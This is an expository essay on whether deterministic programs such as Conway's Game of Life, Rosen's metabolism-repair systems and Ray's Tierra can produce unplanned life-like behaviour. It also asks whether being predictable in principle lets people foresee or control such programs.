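# Can deterministic programs produce life-like behaviour, and does predictability give control?

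## The argument and the terms it turns on

A deterministic program is a list of instructions under which each state of a computer leads to exactly one next state. Living things reproduce, evolve, repair themselves and pursue goals. Mathematicians, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic program could come to do these things without anyone having planned it. The disagreement matters in practice because, if a program only ever does what its instructions contain, whoever wrote them should know what it will do and be able to control it. Ada Lovelace expressed an early version of this idea in 1843, in her notes on Charles Babbage's proposed calculating engine, and Alan Turing disputed it in 1950.

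### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The system runs in finite, deterministic steps.
2. Those steps fix everything the system does.
3. The builder knows, or could work out, everything that the steps fix.
4. Life-like behaviour is not something a builder could know or work out in that way.
5. So life-like behaviour cannot appear in the system by accident.

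A popular version of the argument on HeroX, a crowdsourcing site, starts from the school definition of a function, which gives one output for any input, and concludes: "Computers cannot make choices. They obey rules." On this account, a program stops being fully predictable only when someone feeds it a random number. This conflates two claims, that the program's steps determine the result and that somebody can know the result. A person can accept the first claim and still deny that the program's builder knows the result.

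Support for the premise about life usually comes from outside this argument. Nadin (2017), who works on anticipation in living systems, holds that algorithmic computation is closed to meaning and so "can at most mimic the creative aspects of life". This claim does not depend on what a builder knows. The argument would show that a builder need never be surprised even without the premise about life. Adding the premise makes the conclusion stronger than the words "by accident" suggest, because it also rules out producing life-like behaviour on purpose.

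The argument also depends heavily on what "cannot" means. It may mean that life-like behaviour is impossible in a deterministic system. Supporting that claim requires naming a property of living things and proving that no step-by-step procedure could have it. One clear case of life-like behaviour in a deterministic program would refute the claim, however the program came about.

A weaker claim is that the behaviour is possible but far too improbable to arise unplanned. A single case is little evidence against this, since a skilled designer can build something improbable on purpose. Testing the claim requires knowing how many rules and starting states people have tried, how many of them produced the behaviour, and whether anything in the process favoured it.

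Or "cannot" may mean that the behaviour could not arise unforeseen, because a builder who understands the steps would predict it. The relevant evidence is the record of what builders expected before they ran their systems and mathematical results about prediction, not probabilities. One documented surprise shows that builders sometimes fail to predict what their systems will do, although a defender can reply that a more patient builder would have worked it out.

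### Determinism, repetition and prediction

The mathematician and novelist Rucker (2005), in *Computers Will Be Alive and Intelligent*, defines a computation as a deterministic process that obeys a finitely describable rule. He calls a process deterministic if identical inputs yield identical outputs, and a rule finitely describable if it can be stated in finite length, for example as a program. For a closed system, his definition of determinism is nearly equivalent to the single-step definition, on which the present state and the rules allow exactly one next state. An open system takes in outside data as it runs, so its builder would also need to know those data to predict its behaviour. Rucker thinks outside input explains only part of why human beings, whom he regards as deterministic, are unpredictable. He expects that he could not predict his own mind even during a few hours in a sensory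 deprivation tank.

"Finite" can describe a method or a machine. A finite method has a limited number of instructions but may have unlimited working space. A finite machine also has a limited number of possible states. The distinction matters for the halting problem. Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

A system is repeatable if running it again from the same start gives the same result, even if nobody knew that result before the first run. A system is predictable in principle if some procedure could give the right answer in advance, however much time, memory and precision it needed. It is predictable in practice if a real predictor can use the resources it has to get a good enough answer before the event. For a closed deterministic program with a known start, the state after any given number of steps is predictable in principle, because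 one can run a copy on a faster machine. Questions about what the program will *ever* do are harder, because running it for any given number of steps may not settle them.

Control means acting on a system so that it reaches or stays within a wanted set of states. This definition does not include prediction, so whether control requires prediction is a separate question.

### Emergence

Writers on this subject often describe unplanned large-scale behaviour as "emergent", a word with at least two meanings. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule governing the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly until the moment in question. Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, regardless of what anyone knows. Even a being with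 vastly greater powers of calculation than a human would have to simulate.

The philosopher Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for whatever is unexpected given the low-level principles, so the same pattern can be emergent for a beginner but not for an expert. Bedau's sense is more useful here because it distinguishes behaviour that no shortcut can predict from behaviour that an observer merely lacks the insight to predict.

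Strong emergence is a much larger claim. Chalmers applies the term to large-scale truths that nobody could deduce from the low-level truths, even in principle. In a 1925 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad held that the properties of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes, even though the parts and their arrangement completely determine them. If such properties exist, a builder could know every component and still be unable to work out what the whole will be like. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no scientific use for it. The dispute has little bearing on what programs do, because each later state of a program can be calculated from its rule and starting state.

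### Life-like behaviour and where it comes from

Life-like behaviour is behaviour typical of living things, such as self-reproduction, evolution, self-maintenance or goal-directed action, whatever produces it. This definition leaves open whether the thing is alive, which is the question many critics mostly care about. The preprint *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* summarises their view that a system without the key properties of life cannot be genuinely alive, and so can only simulate sense-making. It cites the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, among others. Someone who holds this view can watch a program copy itself, mutate and adapt, and consistently deny that it is alive. The view therefore gives no assurance about behaviour, since a program that spreads from machine to machine is equally hard to stop whether or not it is alive.

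"By accident" also needs to be distinguished from design and selection. A behaviour is designed if somebody specified it and wrote the rules to produce it. It is selected for if a person or an automatic procedure kept the variants that showed it and discarded the rest, perhaps without any idea of how the successful variants worked. It is an accident in the full sense only if nobody specified it and nothing selected for it. Selection falls in between, since somebody may want the outcome but have no plan for the mechanism. Rucker relies on this possibility when he suggests that people might evolve, or stumble upon, software equivalent to a human mind without being able to understand how it works.

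### A worked example: the R-pentomino

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life at Cambridge, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together in steps. One fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Gardner writes in *The Game of Life, Part I* that Conway experimented for a long time before settling on this rule, and that he wanted the behaviour to be "both interesting and unpredictable".

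The R-pentomino is a pattern of five live cells, roughly in the shape of a letter r. Its first two steps look like this, with # for a live cell:

```
 step 0      step 1      step 2

 . . . .     . . . .     . . # .
 . . # #     . # # #     . # # .
 . # # .     . # . .     # . . #
 . . # .     . # # .     . # # .
```

At the first step, the middle cell has four live neighbours and dies. The two empty corner cells on the left each have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. The other four live cells survive, so there are now six. Anyone can work out further steps with pencil and paper, but the earlier counts give little help in guessing later ones. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in the OEIS, an online catalogue of integer sequences, lists the number of live cells at successive steps as 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, 11.

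The later steps are no more orderly. According to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*, part of the pattern has shrunk to two clusters by step 40. Each would turn into a familiar, orderly arrangement if it were alone, but they are so close together that they collide and produce a large cloud of new growth. Small oscillating figures form at steps 737 and 744, and the activity around them has destroyed both by step 754. The pattern settles at step 1,103, with 116 live cells. As Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* explains, a pattern has settled when every remaining piece is unchanging, oscillates, or is a glider that will never hit anything. A glider is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, and the R-pentomino releases six of them.

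The R-pentomino's close relatives quickly die out or settle down. Five cells can be joined edge to edge in twelve ways, and Gardner gives the outcomes of the other eleven: five vanish before the fifth step, two become a stable figure called a loaf, and four soon become a set of blinking bars called blinkers. (His magazine column had given the numbers as six, two and three, so even these short histories were easy to get wrong.) The blog Do the Math compares the R-pentomino with three patterns that differ from it only in the position of one cell. One is dead after three steps, one is a loaf after five, and one is a set of blinkers after six.

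When Gardner (1970) wrote *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, Conway had followed the pattern for 460 steps and still did not know how it would end. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan, at Case Western Reserve University, first established the ending. Conway also misjudged what his rule allowed, though he had chosen it himself and could state it in two sentences. He conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 for a proof or a disproof. Other players disproved the conjecture by finding glider guns, which emit gliders forever.

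The R-pentomino was deterministic and repeatable from the beginning. Its state at step 1,103 was predictable in principle in 1970, but Conway had not been able to predict it in practice. People could use its repeatability to foresee that state only after someone had completed a run. Bedau uses the same pattern to illustrate weak emergence, on the ground that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run. His caution is appropriate, because people can lack a shortcut without having proved that none exists, and the example would no longer fit his definition if someone found one. Chalmers classes gliders as only weakly emergent, since they follow from the rule and the starting state by plain calculation.

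The glider is also an example of an unplanned origin. The R-pentomino releases its first glider at step 69. Richard Guy noticed it, and according to LifeWiki it was the first glider anyone had seen. Conway had not designed it, and no procedure was selecting patterns that moved. However, he had picked the rule for its lively behaviour, so it was no accident that something lively appeared.

This is good evidence against the premise that a builder knows what the program's steps determine, at least if "knows" means knowing in practice and in time. It isn't evidence that such surprises are typical, since most programmers try to write programs whose results they can foresee and Conway was trying to do the opposite. It also doesn't bear on the premise about life, because a glider moves and keeps its form but does not repair itself or evolve.

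### Where the positions divide

Rosen and his followers hold that no algorithm can amount to a living thing, and that a program can at best imitate one. Rucker, like many people who work with cellular automata, holds that simple deterministic rules are enough, and that the hard part is finding the right ones. In a line of thought running from Turing to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whether a program is deterministic matters less than whether people can foresee and understand the outcome. Wiener worried in 1960, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, that designers and operators lose an effective understanding of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and so might not foresee harm while they can still intervene.

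Rosen's followers and Rucker disagree about whether life is computable at all. A second dispute, which experiments can do more to settle, is whether life-like behaviour has already arisen in programs whose programmers neither designed it nor selected for it. Wiener's worry depends on how much it helps people that a system is predictable in principle when they cannot finish the prediction in time. It also raises the question of whether they need the prediction. A person may be able to keep a system within safe limits without knowing its course, or may know its course exactly and be unable to change it.

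## The case that no algorithm can amount to a living thing

Robert Rosen made the most determined attempt to prove that no algorithm can amount to a living thing. He began work on the underlying theory in the late 1950s and published his proof in his 1991 book *Life Itself*. The proof rests on organisms' ability to produce the things that keep them working.

### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

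Rosen took two terms from Aristotle. Suppose a function f turns an input a into an output b. One can answer "why b?" with "because of a", which Rosen called the material cause, or "because of f", which he called the efficient cause. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, explain how he used these terms to separate biology from physics. A physicist can explain the present state of a system by an earlier state and a dynamic law, but cannot then explain why that law holds. A biologist who asks why a cell contains the enzymes that drive its chemistry can answer that the cell made them.

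Rosen called his model of this a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R) system. It has three maps.

- Metabolism is B = f(A). A is the material and energy that the organism takes in, and B is the network of biochemical reactions that results. The map f stands for whatever brings the conversion about, roughly the enzymes and the cell membrane.
- Repair is f = Φ(B). Enzymes do not last, so something has to keep producing f. The map Φ does this, with B as its raw material.
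- Replication is Φ = β(f). Φ does not last either, so a further map, β, has to produce it.

This invites the question of what produces β. A fourth map would need a fifth to produce it, and so on without end. Rosen avoided the regress by bending the chain into a loop. He identified β with B, which metabolism already produces, and the system became:

```
 B = f(A)     metabolism produces B
 f = Φ(B)     repair produces f
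 Φ = B(f)     replication produces Φ
```

B, the product of metabolism, now also produces Φ. The system itself produces all three efficient causes (f, Φ and B), which is what Rosen meant by "closed to efficient causation". *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains that an organism is still open to material causation, because matter constantly flows through it. A car also takes in fuel, but running it does not produce a new engine.

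*Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) describes the basic idea, that an organism must generate its own catalysts, as uncontroversial. Rosen's formal model is more open to question. It contains no membrane, and Rosen never worked through an example in chemical notation. He thought that the replication map followed from the structure of the system, but *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) disputes this and treats the map as a separate postulate about living things. Mossio and colleagues find the model's last equation biologically implausible. If f includes the enzymes and Φ corresponds roughly to the nucleic acids, the equation means that the cell makes nucleic acids out of enzymes, whereas real cells use enzymes to make them from other molecules.

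### The proof that the loop is not computable

Rosen argued that no computer could hold a complete model of such a loop. His book is hard to follow, and the clearest reconstruction of the proof is by two of its critics, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (Chu and Ho, 2006). Rosen used "mechanism" to mean, in effect, a system that a finite list of states describes completely, so that the list at one moment determines everything the system does later (or at least the probabilities). Computers are mechanisms in this sense. He held that one can take any mechanism apart, describe each part separately and put the descriptions back together with nothing missing. He concluded that each function of a mechanism belongs to a particular part.

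The proof works by contradiction and uses a slightly different loop, in which f turns A into B and also turns B into Φ. Suppose that this loop is a mechanism. Then f must divide into two parts, one for each task. Both parts need repair, so Φ must also divide in two, with one half to repair each part of f. But only one part of f maintains Φ, so at least one half of Φ goes without maintenance. Adding another part to maintain that half only creates one more thing to maintain. No finite set of parts closes the loop, so Rosen concluded that the loop is not a mechanism and that no computer can fully model an organism. He allowed that people can compute models of particular aspects of organisms, but claimed that no collection of such models adds up to the whole.

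Chu and Ho reject the assumption that every function of a machine sits in a particular part. Their counterexample is a cellular automaton large enough to contain a working machine. They add a second grid of the same size, with every cell idle, and treat the two grids as one system. If Rosen is right, some cell in the first grid carries out one of the machine's functions. But if the machine is in the second grid instead and the first is idle, that same cell, still described by the same variable, has no function. So whether a cell has a function depends on what the rest of the system is doing. The glider in the Game of Life is a simpler example. It travels across the grid although no cell moves, and any one cell belongs to it for only a few steps.

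This leaves Rosen's defenders with a dilemma. If ordinary machines do not have their functions in particular parts, Rosen has found a similarity between organisms and machines. If his diagrams are the wrong way to represent a machine, comparing an organism's diagram with a machine's proves nothing about either. Chu and Ho conclude that the proof is wrong, but not that life in a computer is possible. In a second article, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they write that nobody has produced a convincing example of a living system in a computer or a hard argument against the possibility.

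A. H. Louie, Rosen's most persistent defender, replied in 2007 that the criticism was mistaken and beside the point. He argued that Rosen had said life is not computable, but had never said artificial life is impossible. On this reading, a cell that chemists built in a laboratory would not contradict the theorem, but a program would still not be alive. According to Mossio and colleagues, Louie and his co-workers argue that Rosen's loop is impredicative and that no algorithm can handle impredicative structures. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that already includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does.

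### A loop of programs

Mossio and colleagues took a more direct approach and wrote down a computable solution to Rosen's equations. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church introduced in the early 1930s. It can express everything a Turing machine can compute. Any expression in it can serve as a function, an input or an output, depending on its position, and Rosen's B requires this flexibility.

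In this notation, xy means "x applied to y", and the three equations become fA = B, ΦB = f and Bf = Φ. Substituting for B and Φ leaves one equation with f on both sides:

```
 f = ((fA)f)(fA)
```

This circular equation has a standard solution. Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation becomes f = Gf, so applying G to f leaves f unchanged. Mathematicians call such an f a fixed point of G. The lambda calculus contains an expression, Y, that produces a fixed point for any operation, so f = YG is a solution. B is then (YG)A, and Φ is B applied to YG. All three are finite strings of symbols. The program f outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs f again. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming".

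They also answer the point about impredicativity. Rosen's three terms refer to one another, which makes them circular, but none refers to a collection that is still being defined, so they are not impredicative. Even impredicative systems can be computable. One of them, system F, provided the logical basis for a family of programming languages. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey had argued, like Louie, that impredicativity rules out computation, but by 2008 they accepted that it does not necessarily do so.

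Two parts of Rosen's theorem survive, though neither is as strong as he wanted. One depends on his definition of a computable function, which requires the machine to stop after a finite number of steps, whereas the loop of programs never stops. Mossio and colleagues grant that Rosen's proof could be formally correct on this definition, but they think the definition is too narrow. No useful theory of computation can leave out programs that run forever, because a universal machine must be able to run any program, including those. The requirement is also odd for organisms, since a cell whose metabolism had stopped would be dead.

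The other part of the argument concerns hardware. Rosen distinguished a model from a simulation. In a model, the causes in the formal system must correspond to the causes in the organism. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes its tape, and no program produces the head that runs it. Mossio and colleagues accept that life is not computable in this sense. A simulation only represents the organism's enzymes as data for the head to work on, and the data can then maintain one another in a circle. The theorem correctly implies that a program does not manufacture its own computer, and so depends on somebody else to keep the hardware going. But it does not restrict what the program can do while the hardware runs, which is when any life-like behaviour would occur.

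Mossio and colleagues describe their solution as an existence proof with no particular biological interest. They suspect that a full model of life might not be computable for other reasons, such as the turbulent dynamics inside a cell, though they say nobody has a formal argument for this.

Later work on Rosen has tended to bring time into the loop. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that the uncomputability argument assumes one can model a living system without regard to time or to what it is made of. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, by Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), develops a similar idea. If all the parts of the loop had to produce one another at the same instant, none could come first. Over time this problem disappears, because the enzymes a cell has now make the enzymes it will have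 later. They regard the lambda-calculus solution as the outline of a rigorous theory, but see a large gap between this mathematics and plausible biological mechanisms. They also think that existing tools struggle with systems that rewrite their own rules, which they treat as a research problem. They remark that software engineers avoid self-modifying code because it is unpredictable and uncontrollable, and that researchers in artificial life want it for the same reasons.

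### Jaeger's three differences

Johannes Jaeger still finds the Rosen-style arguments convincing, but he does not rely on them. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) sets out three differences between organisms and algorithms. He focuses on agency, by which he means the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. He thinks every organism has this ability, even bacteria.

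One difference is that a cell makes itself. It makes proteins, nucleic acids and fats, which take on their working shapes only in the carefully regulated fluid inside the cell. The cell regulates this fluid by controlling what passes through its membrane, and it also makes the membrane and its transport proteins. Jaeger argues that because a cell must keep making itself or cease to exist, it has a goal that nobody gave it. An algorithm has no such need. People can store, delete and reload it without affecting how well it works, and its goals always come from somebody else.

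Jaeger concedes that he sees no reason why an algorithm could not emulate self-manufacture, citing Mossio and colleagues as well as self-producing patterns in cellular automata. But he denies that the emulation would be alive or have the full potential of an organism. We can also infer less about behaviour from his point about goals than it may seem, because a person can give a program a goal without knowing how the program will pursue it. And someone who thinks a program could have its own goals may reply that organisms did not choose the laws of physics, which existed before any cells did. The rule of a cellular automaton might relate to the patterns on its grid in the same way.

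Jaeger's next difference is that hardware and software are separate in a computer but inseparable in a cell. Engineers keep them apart so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, enzymes read the genome, which encodes those same enzymes, as if the tape of a Turing machine produced the head that reads it. The comparison is still too simple, because a protein folds into its working shape through a physical process that depends on conditions in the whole cell, and the genome contains no code for that process. The physicist Howard Pattee called this interdependence of symbols and matter "semantic closure", and he described computer simulation, by contrast, as almost free of physics. Like the surviving part of Rosen's theorem, this difference concerns how computers are built. Jaeger allows that an algorithm could in theory overcome it by generating its own hardware, though he thinks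 suitable materials and designs are a long way off.

The remaining difference is between large and small worlds, terms that Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. An algorithm operates in a small world, where a programmer or a data set has already defined every variable. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are not clearly defined. An organism therefore has to work out what matters before it can solve a problem. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because to search for relevant features it needs a well-defined set of candidates, and drawing up that set already requires deciding what is relevant. Even a bacterium manages this, because evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison.

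The bacterium is a questionable example for Jaeger's purpose. Its inherited solution is a fairly simple mechanism, and a programmer could write one that responds to the same chemicals. Jaeger would say that how the bacterium acquired the mechanism matters, through a history of surviving in a world that nobody had defined. That may be so, but then his argument is about origins and does not identify anything the bacterium does that a program could not do.

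Jaeger's account of large language models comes closest to the claim that a program can only do what its steps contain. Some researchers think that meaning, or even agency, could emerge in such a model because it picks up so many patterns in its training text. Jaeger replies that these correlations are not really higher-level phenomena, because they are "fully precoded in the data", even if hidden from "limited human observers". Conway's rule and the R-pentomino's five live cells precode its gliders in the same sense, so Jaeger's claim is compatible with any amount of surprise to observers.

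In 2023 he judged it extremely unlikely that a general artificial intelligence would run free outside its computing environment, and he advised people to worry about the effects of narrower systems instead. The three differences are not enough to support this forecast. They may show that a program cannot have goals the way a cell does, but if people give a program a goal and the means to act on other machines, it could still do harm that nobody intended.

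### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Jaeger also draws on the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli, who argue that evolution keeps producing new uses for existing things and that nobody can list these uses in advance. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly. What a feather can be used for depends on the animal, its way of life and its surroundings, all of which keep changing. On this view, an algorithm searches a set of possibilities that somebody has defined, and no such set exists for the uses of a feather. Jaeger concludes that living things can behave and evolve in ways that are "not foreseeable, even in principle".

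If this is correct, it marks a real difference from a closed deterministic program, whose state after any given number of steps is predictable in principle. But this difference does not rule out something new appearing in a program. A programmer who sets up an evolving system has to specify how the elements behave, but not what they might be useful for. Conway's rule contains no description of gliders, or of their later use as signals in working computers that people built inside the Game of Life. One could in theory list every arrangement of cells on a finite grid, but the list would not show what any of them was useful for.

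Defenders of Kauffman and Roli can reply that the grid's basic terms, live and dead cells, never change, while evolution changes the terms a biologist needs to describe an organism. Whether this is a difference between organisms and programs, or only between two levels of description, depends on whether physics also has fixed basic terms. Someone who thinks it does will say that feathers are patterns of atoms, just as gliders are patterns of live and dead cells.

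### Can complex systems be modelled?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can build artificial general intelligence, a single system with the full range of human mental abilities. They base this on the limits of mathematical models, not on an uncomputable loop in organisms. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023). They claim that engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that no model can predict a complex system accurately enough for engineers to rely on.

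Landgrebe and Smith support the step about prediction by arguing that averaging a complex system's behaviour over space and time loses information, and that its next behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Statistical methods that learn from samples therefore have no stable pattern to learn. A program can store and consult its history, so the dependence on the past is not an obstacle in itself. The lack of a stable pattern is more serious, at least for someone who wants exact predictions.

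Rapaport replies that this shows a practical impossibility, not a logical one. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no other type could exist, and they do not try to. Rapaport adds that one of the works they cite describes complex systems as algorithmic.

He also doubts that anyone needs the perfect model. Human drivers make mistakes, so a self-driving car does not have to be perfect to match them. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulating it, which means also going through the same internal steps. Many researchers in artificial intelligence want only simulation, which does not require copying the brain.

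Another difficulty is that the argument assumes engineers must understand and model a living system before they can reproduce what it does. At most, this rules out copying such a system on purpose. It doesn't rule out producing the same behaviour by accident. For example, the glider in Conway's Game of Life was found without anyone modelling something that moves.

Landgrebe and Smith also contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, which follow strict rules and which they say people can predict "almost exactly". The R-pentomino, which follows strict rules, is a counterexample. The book is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", but if strict rules do not guarantee predictability, the contrast gives little reason for confidence about what programs will do.

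### Simulation and realisation

Most of these writers rely at some point on the idea that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched. He was writing about minds. In his Chinese room example, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible answers without understanding any of them. Critics suggested that a robot with cameras and motors would do better than the man in the room. Searle answered that the camera only supplies more symbols.

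In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) restate the argument and connect it with Alexander Lerchner's recent work on what he calls the abstraction fallacy, the mistake of treating a computational description of a physical process as the process itself. They argue that a computation exists only relative to an observer who decides which physical states count as which symbols. Some philosophers object that computation is a real property of certain mechanisms, including the brain. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone still has to choose where the mechanism begins and ends and how to divide up its states. They conclude that consciousness depends on the kind of physical organisation that metabolism sustains. Like Searle, they leave open the possibility that an artificial system could have the right physical organisation.

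Even if all of this is right, we can infer little from it about what a machine will do. Bishop and Nasuto accept that behaviour can look exactly like genuine agency with no understanding behind it. They also treat the electrical signals in a digital circuit as ordinary physical causes. An observer may be free to choose how to interpret those signals, but that choice doesn't change how the motor they drive will turn.

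Christopher Langton, who gave the field of artificial life its name, disagreed with Searle. He held that life depends on how matter is organised, not on what the matter is. If so, a program with the right organisation would be alive rather than a simulation of life. The rainstorm example does not settle this disagreement because, although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, simulated addition gives a real sum. Rosen and Jaeger think that life resembles the storm, because an organism has to make its own material parts, while Langton thought that it resembles addition. Langton's view is easier to defend for reproduction taken by itself, because a program that copies itself leaves a second copy in the computer's memory, which takes up real storage and processing time.

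## The case that simple deterministic rules are enough

Efforts to build life-like deterministic programs also began with reproduction. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine would have to be organised to build a complete copy of itself. Without a computer, he worked out a design for a cellular automaton whose cells each have 29 possible states. Arthur Burks completed the manuscript and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

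### Machines designed to copy themselves

Self-copying seems to lead to a regress, much like the one in Rosen's model, where every producer needs a producer of its own. A machine that builds from descriptions needs a description of itself. A complete copy needs that description too, so the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Von Neumann stopped the regress by using a single description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

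- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and then attaches the duplicate to the new machine;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, which does not mention itself.

The constructor follows the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the offspring. The offspring now has all four parts and can reproduce in the same way. Cells also use their genes in these two ways, reading them to make proteins and copying them before dividing. Biologists worked out the details only after von Neumann had described the logic.

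The design also allows heredity. If someone adds the plan of an extra device to the description, the offspring will have that device even though the parent did not, and will pass it on. A machine can therefore build something more complicated than itself.

Later researchers simplified the design. Edgar Codd showed in 1968 that eight states per cell were enough. In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped von Neumann's requirement that the machine be able to build anything it has a description of, and asked only that it copy itself. His loop has 86 cells and makes a copy in 151 steps. A train of signals circulates inside a sheathed loop with a short arm sticking out. Each time the train passes the arm, a copy of the signals runs down it, lengthening it and turning it left. After four sides, the arm closes into a second loop with the signals already running inside it. The signals are both used as building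 instructions and copied, as in von Neumann's machine.

Langton wrote his cell rule to make this particular loop work. Conway had a more general aim for the Game of Life. Inspired by von Neumann's machines, he wanted a simple rule that might also allow machines that could build anything they were given a description of. Working self-copying patterns came only decades later. In 2010 Andrew Wade built Gemini, a pattern that constructs a copy of itself and erases the original over about 34 million steps. In 2013 Dave Greene built one that leaves the original in place.

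These machines show that a deterministic system can reproduce. They provide almost no evidence about whether self-reproduction can arise by accident, because skilled people designed every one of them. In the 1982 book *Winning Ways*, Conway and his co-authors guessed that self-reproducing creatures would eventually appear in a large enough Life grid with a random start, but nobody has seen this happen.

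### Dennett on action in a deterministic world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life to argue that determinism leaves room for action and control. In his 1991 article "Real Patterns" he described the same grid at several levels. At the lowest level there are only cells, and Conway's rule predicts each of them exactly. At a higher level there are gliders and eaters, which are stable figures that can destroy an arriving glider and regain their shape within four steps. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict much with little calculation, although a stray glider may make the prediction wrong. Dennett also imagined a computer made of Life patterns running a chess program. An observer who recognised the program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, which takes far less work than updating the cells.

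In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argued that determinism does not make everything inevitable. A deterministic world could contain structures that detect an approaching danger and get out of its way. These structures would avoid some harms, and any harm they avoided must have been avoidable.

One objection is that if the structure was always going to move, the harm was never going to happen, so the structure avoided nothing. This depends on what "could have happened" means. In a deterministic world, exactly the same state can't lead to a different outcome. But Dennett thinks people normally mean something looser, about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. In that sense the harm could have happened, because a glider would have destroyed a structure that couldn't detect it.

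The looser meaning is enough for control. A thermostat keeps a room warm by switching the heating on whenever the room is cold, and nobody thinks it would work better if it could sometimes do otherwise. Dennett's argument therefore removes a reason to think that programs cannot act towards goals, but it does not explain how such action could arise without a designer.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray tested what would happen if he designed only reproduction and left the rest to evolution. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a virtual computer called Tierra with a 60,000-byte block of memory, which he called the soup. He put one hand-written program into it, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random errors introduced mutations.

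Ray designed Tierra's machine language so that programs could evolve. In an ordinary machine language, almost every random change breaks the program. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and a program jumps by naming a pattern instead of a numerical address. The computer searches outwards in both directions for the complementary pattern, and the program continues from there. The ancestor has 80 instructions, 48 of which do nothing when they run. According to Ray (1995), these 48 form groups of four that mark twelve places in the code, such as the beginning, the end and the copy procedure.

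Each program could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run its neighbours' code, which made parasites possible. The typical parasite was 45 instructions long and had no copy procedure. When it reached the instruction to call one, the search for the matching pattern ran past the parasite's own end and stopped at a neighbour's copy procedure, which then copied the parasite. Because the parasite was shorter than its host, it took less time to copy.

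In a longer account, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes what followed. Some programs evolved immunity to the parasites, and then some parasites evolved a way round it. Hyper-parasites used the parasites' processor time to reproduce and drove the parasites to extinction. The programs that evolved next could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded the groups. The smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and, according to the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*, reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Ray told the magazine that "innovation was the surprising thing" and that he had no idea all these types would appear.

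Nobody wrote the parasites, and no part of the system specifically rewarded parasitism. Competition favoured whatever left the most copies, and using a neighbour's code was one way to do that. Tierra is therefore good evidence that new life-like behaviour can appear unplanned in a system that already reproduces. It doesn't show where reproduction comes from, because Ray supplied that himself. He said he was skipping the origin of life to study its diversification.

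Ray thought that evolving programs in the machine code of real computers could lead to viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. He ran his experiment inside a virtual computer, where, he wrote, the programs were no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. He could not predict what would evolve, but he expected the virtual computer to contain anything that did.

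### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

It is hard to estimate a probability from Tierra's history. The physicist Christoph Adami, who calls Tierra "a proof of concept" in *Digital Evolution*, wanted a system for controlled experiments, and began developing Avida with students in the 1990s. But the builders did not always know what their code allowed, and some mornings they found that evolution had taken a strange course overnight because of a bug.

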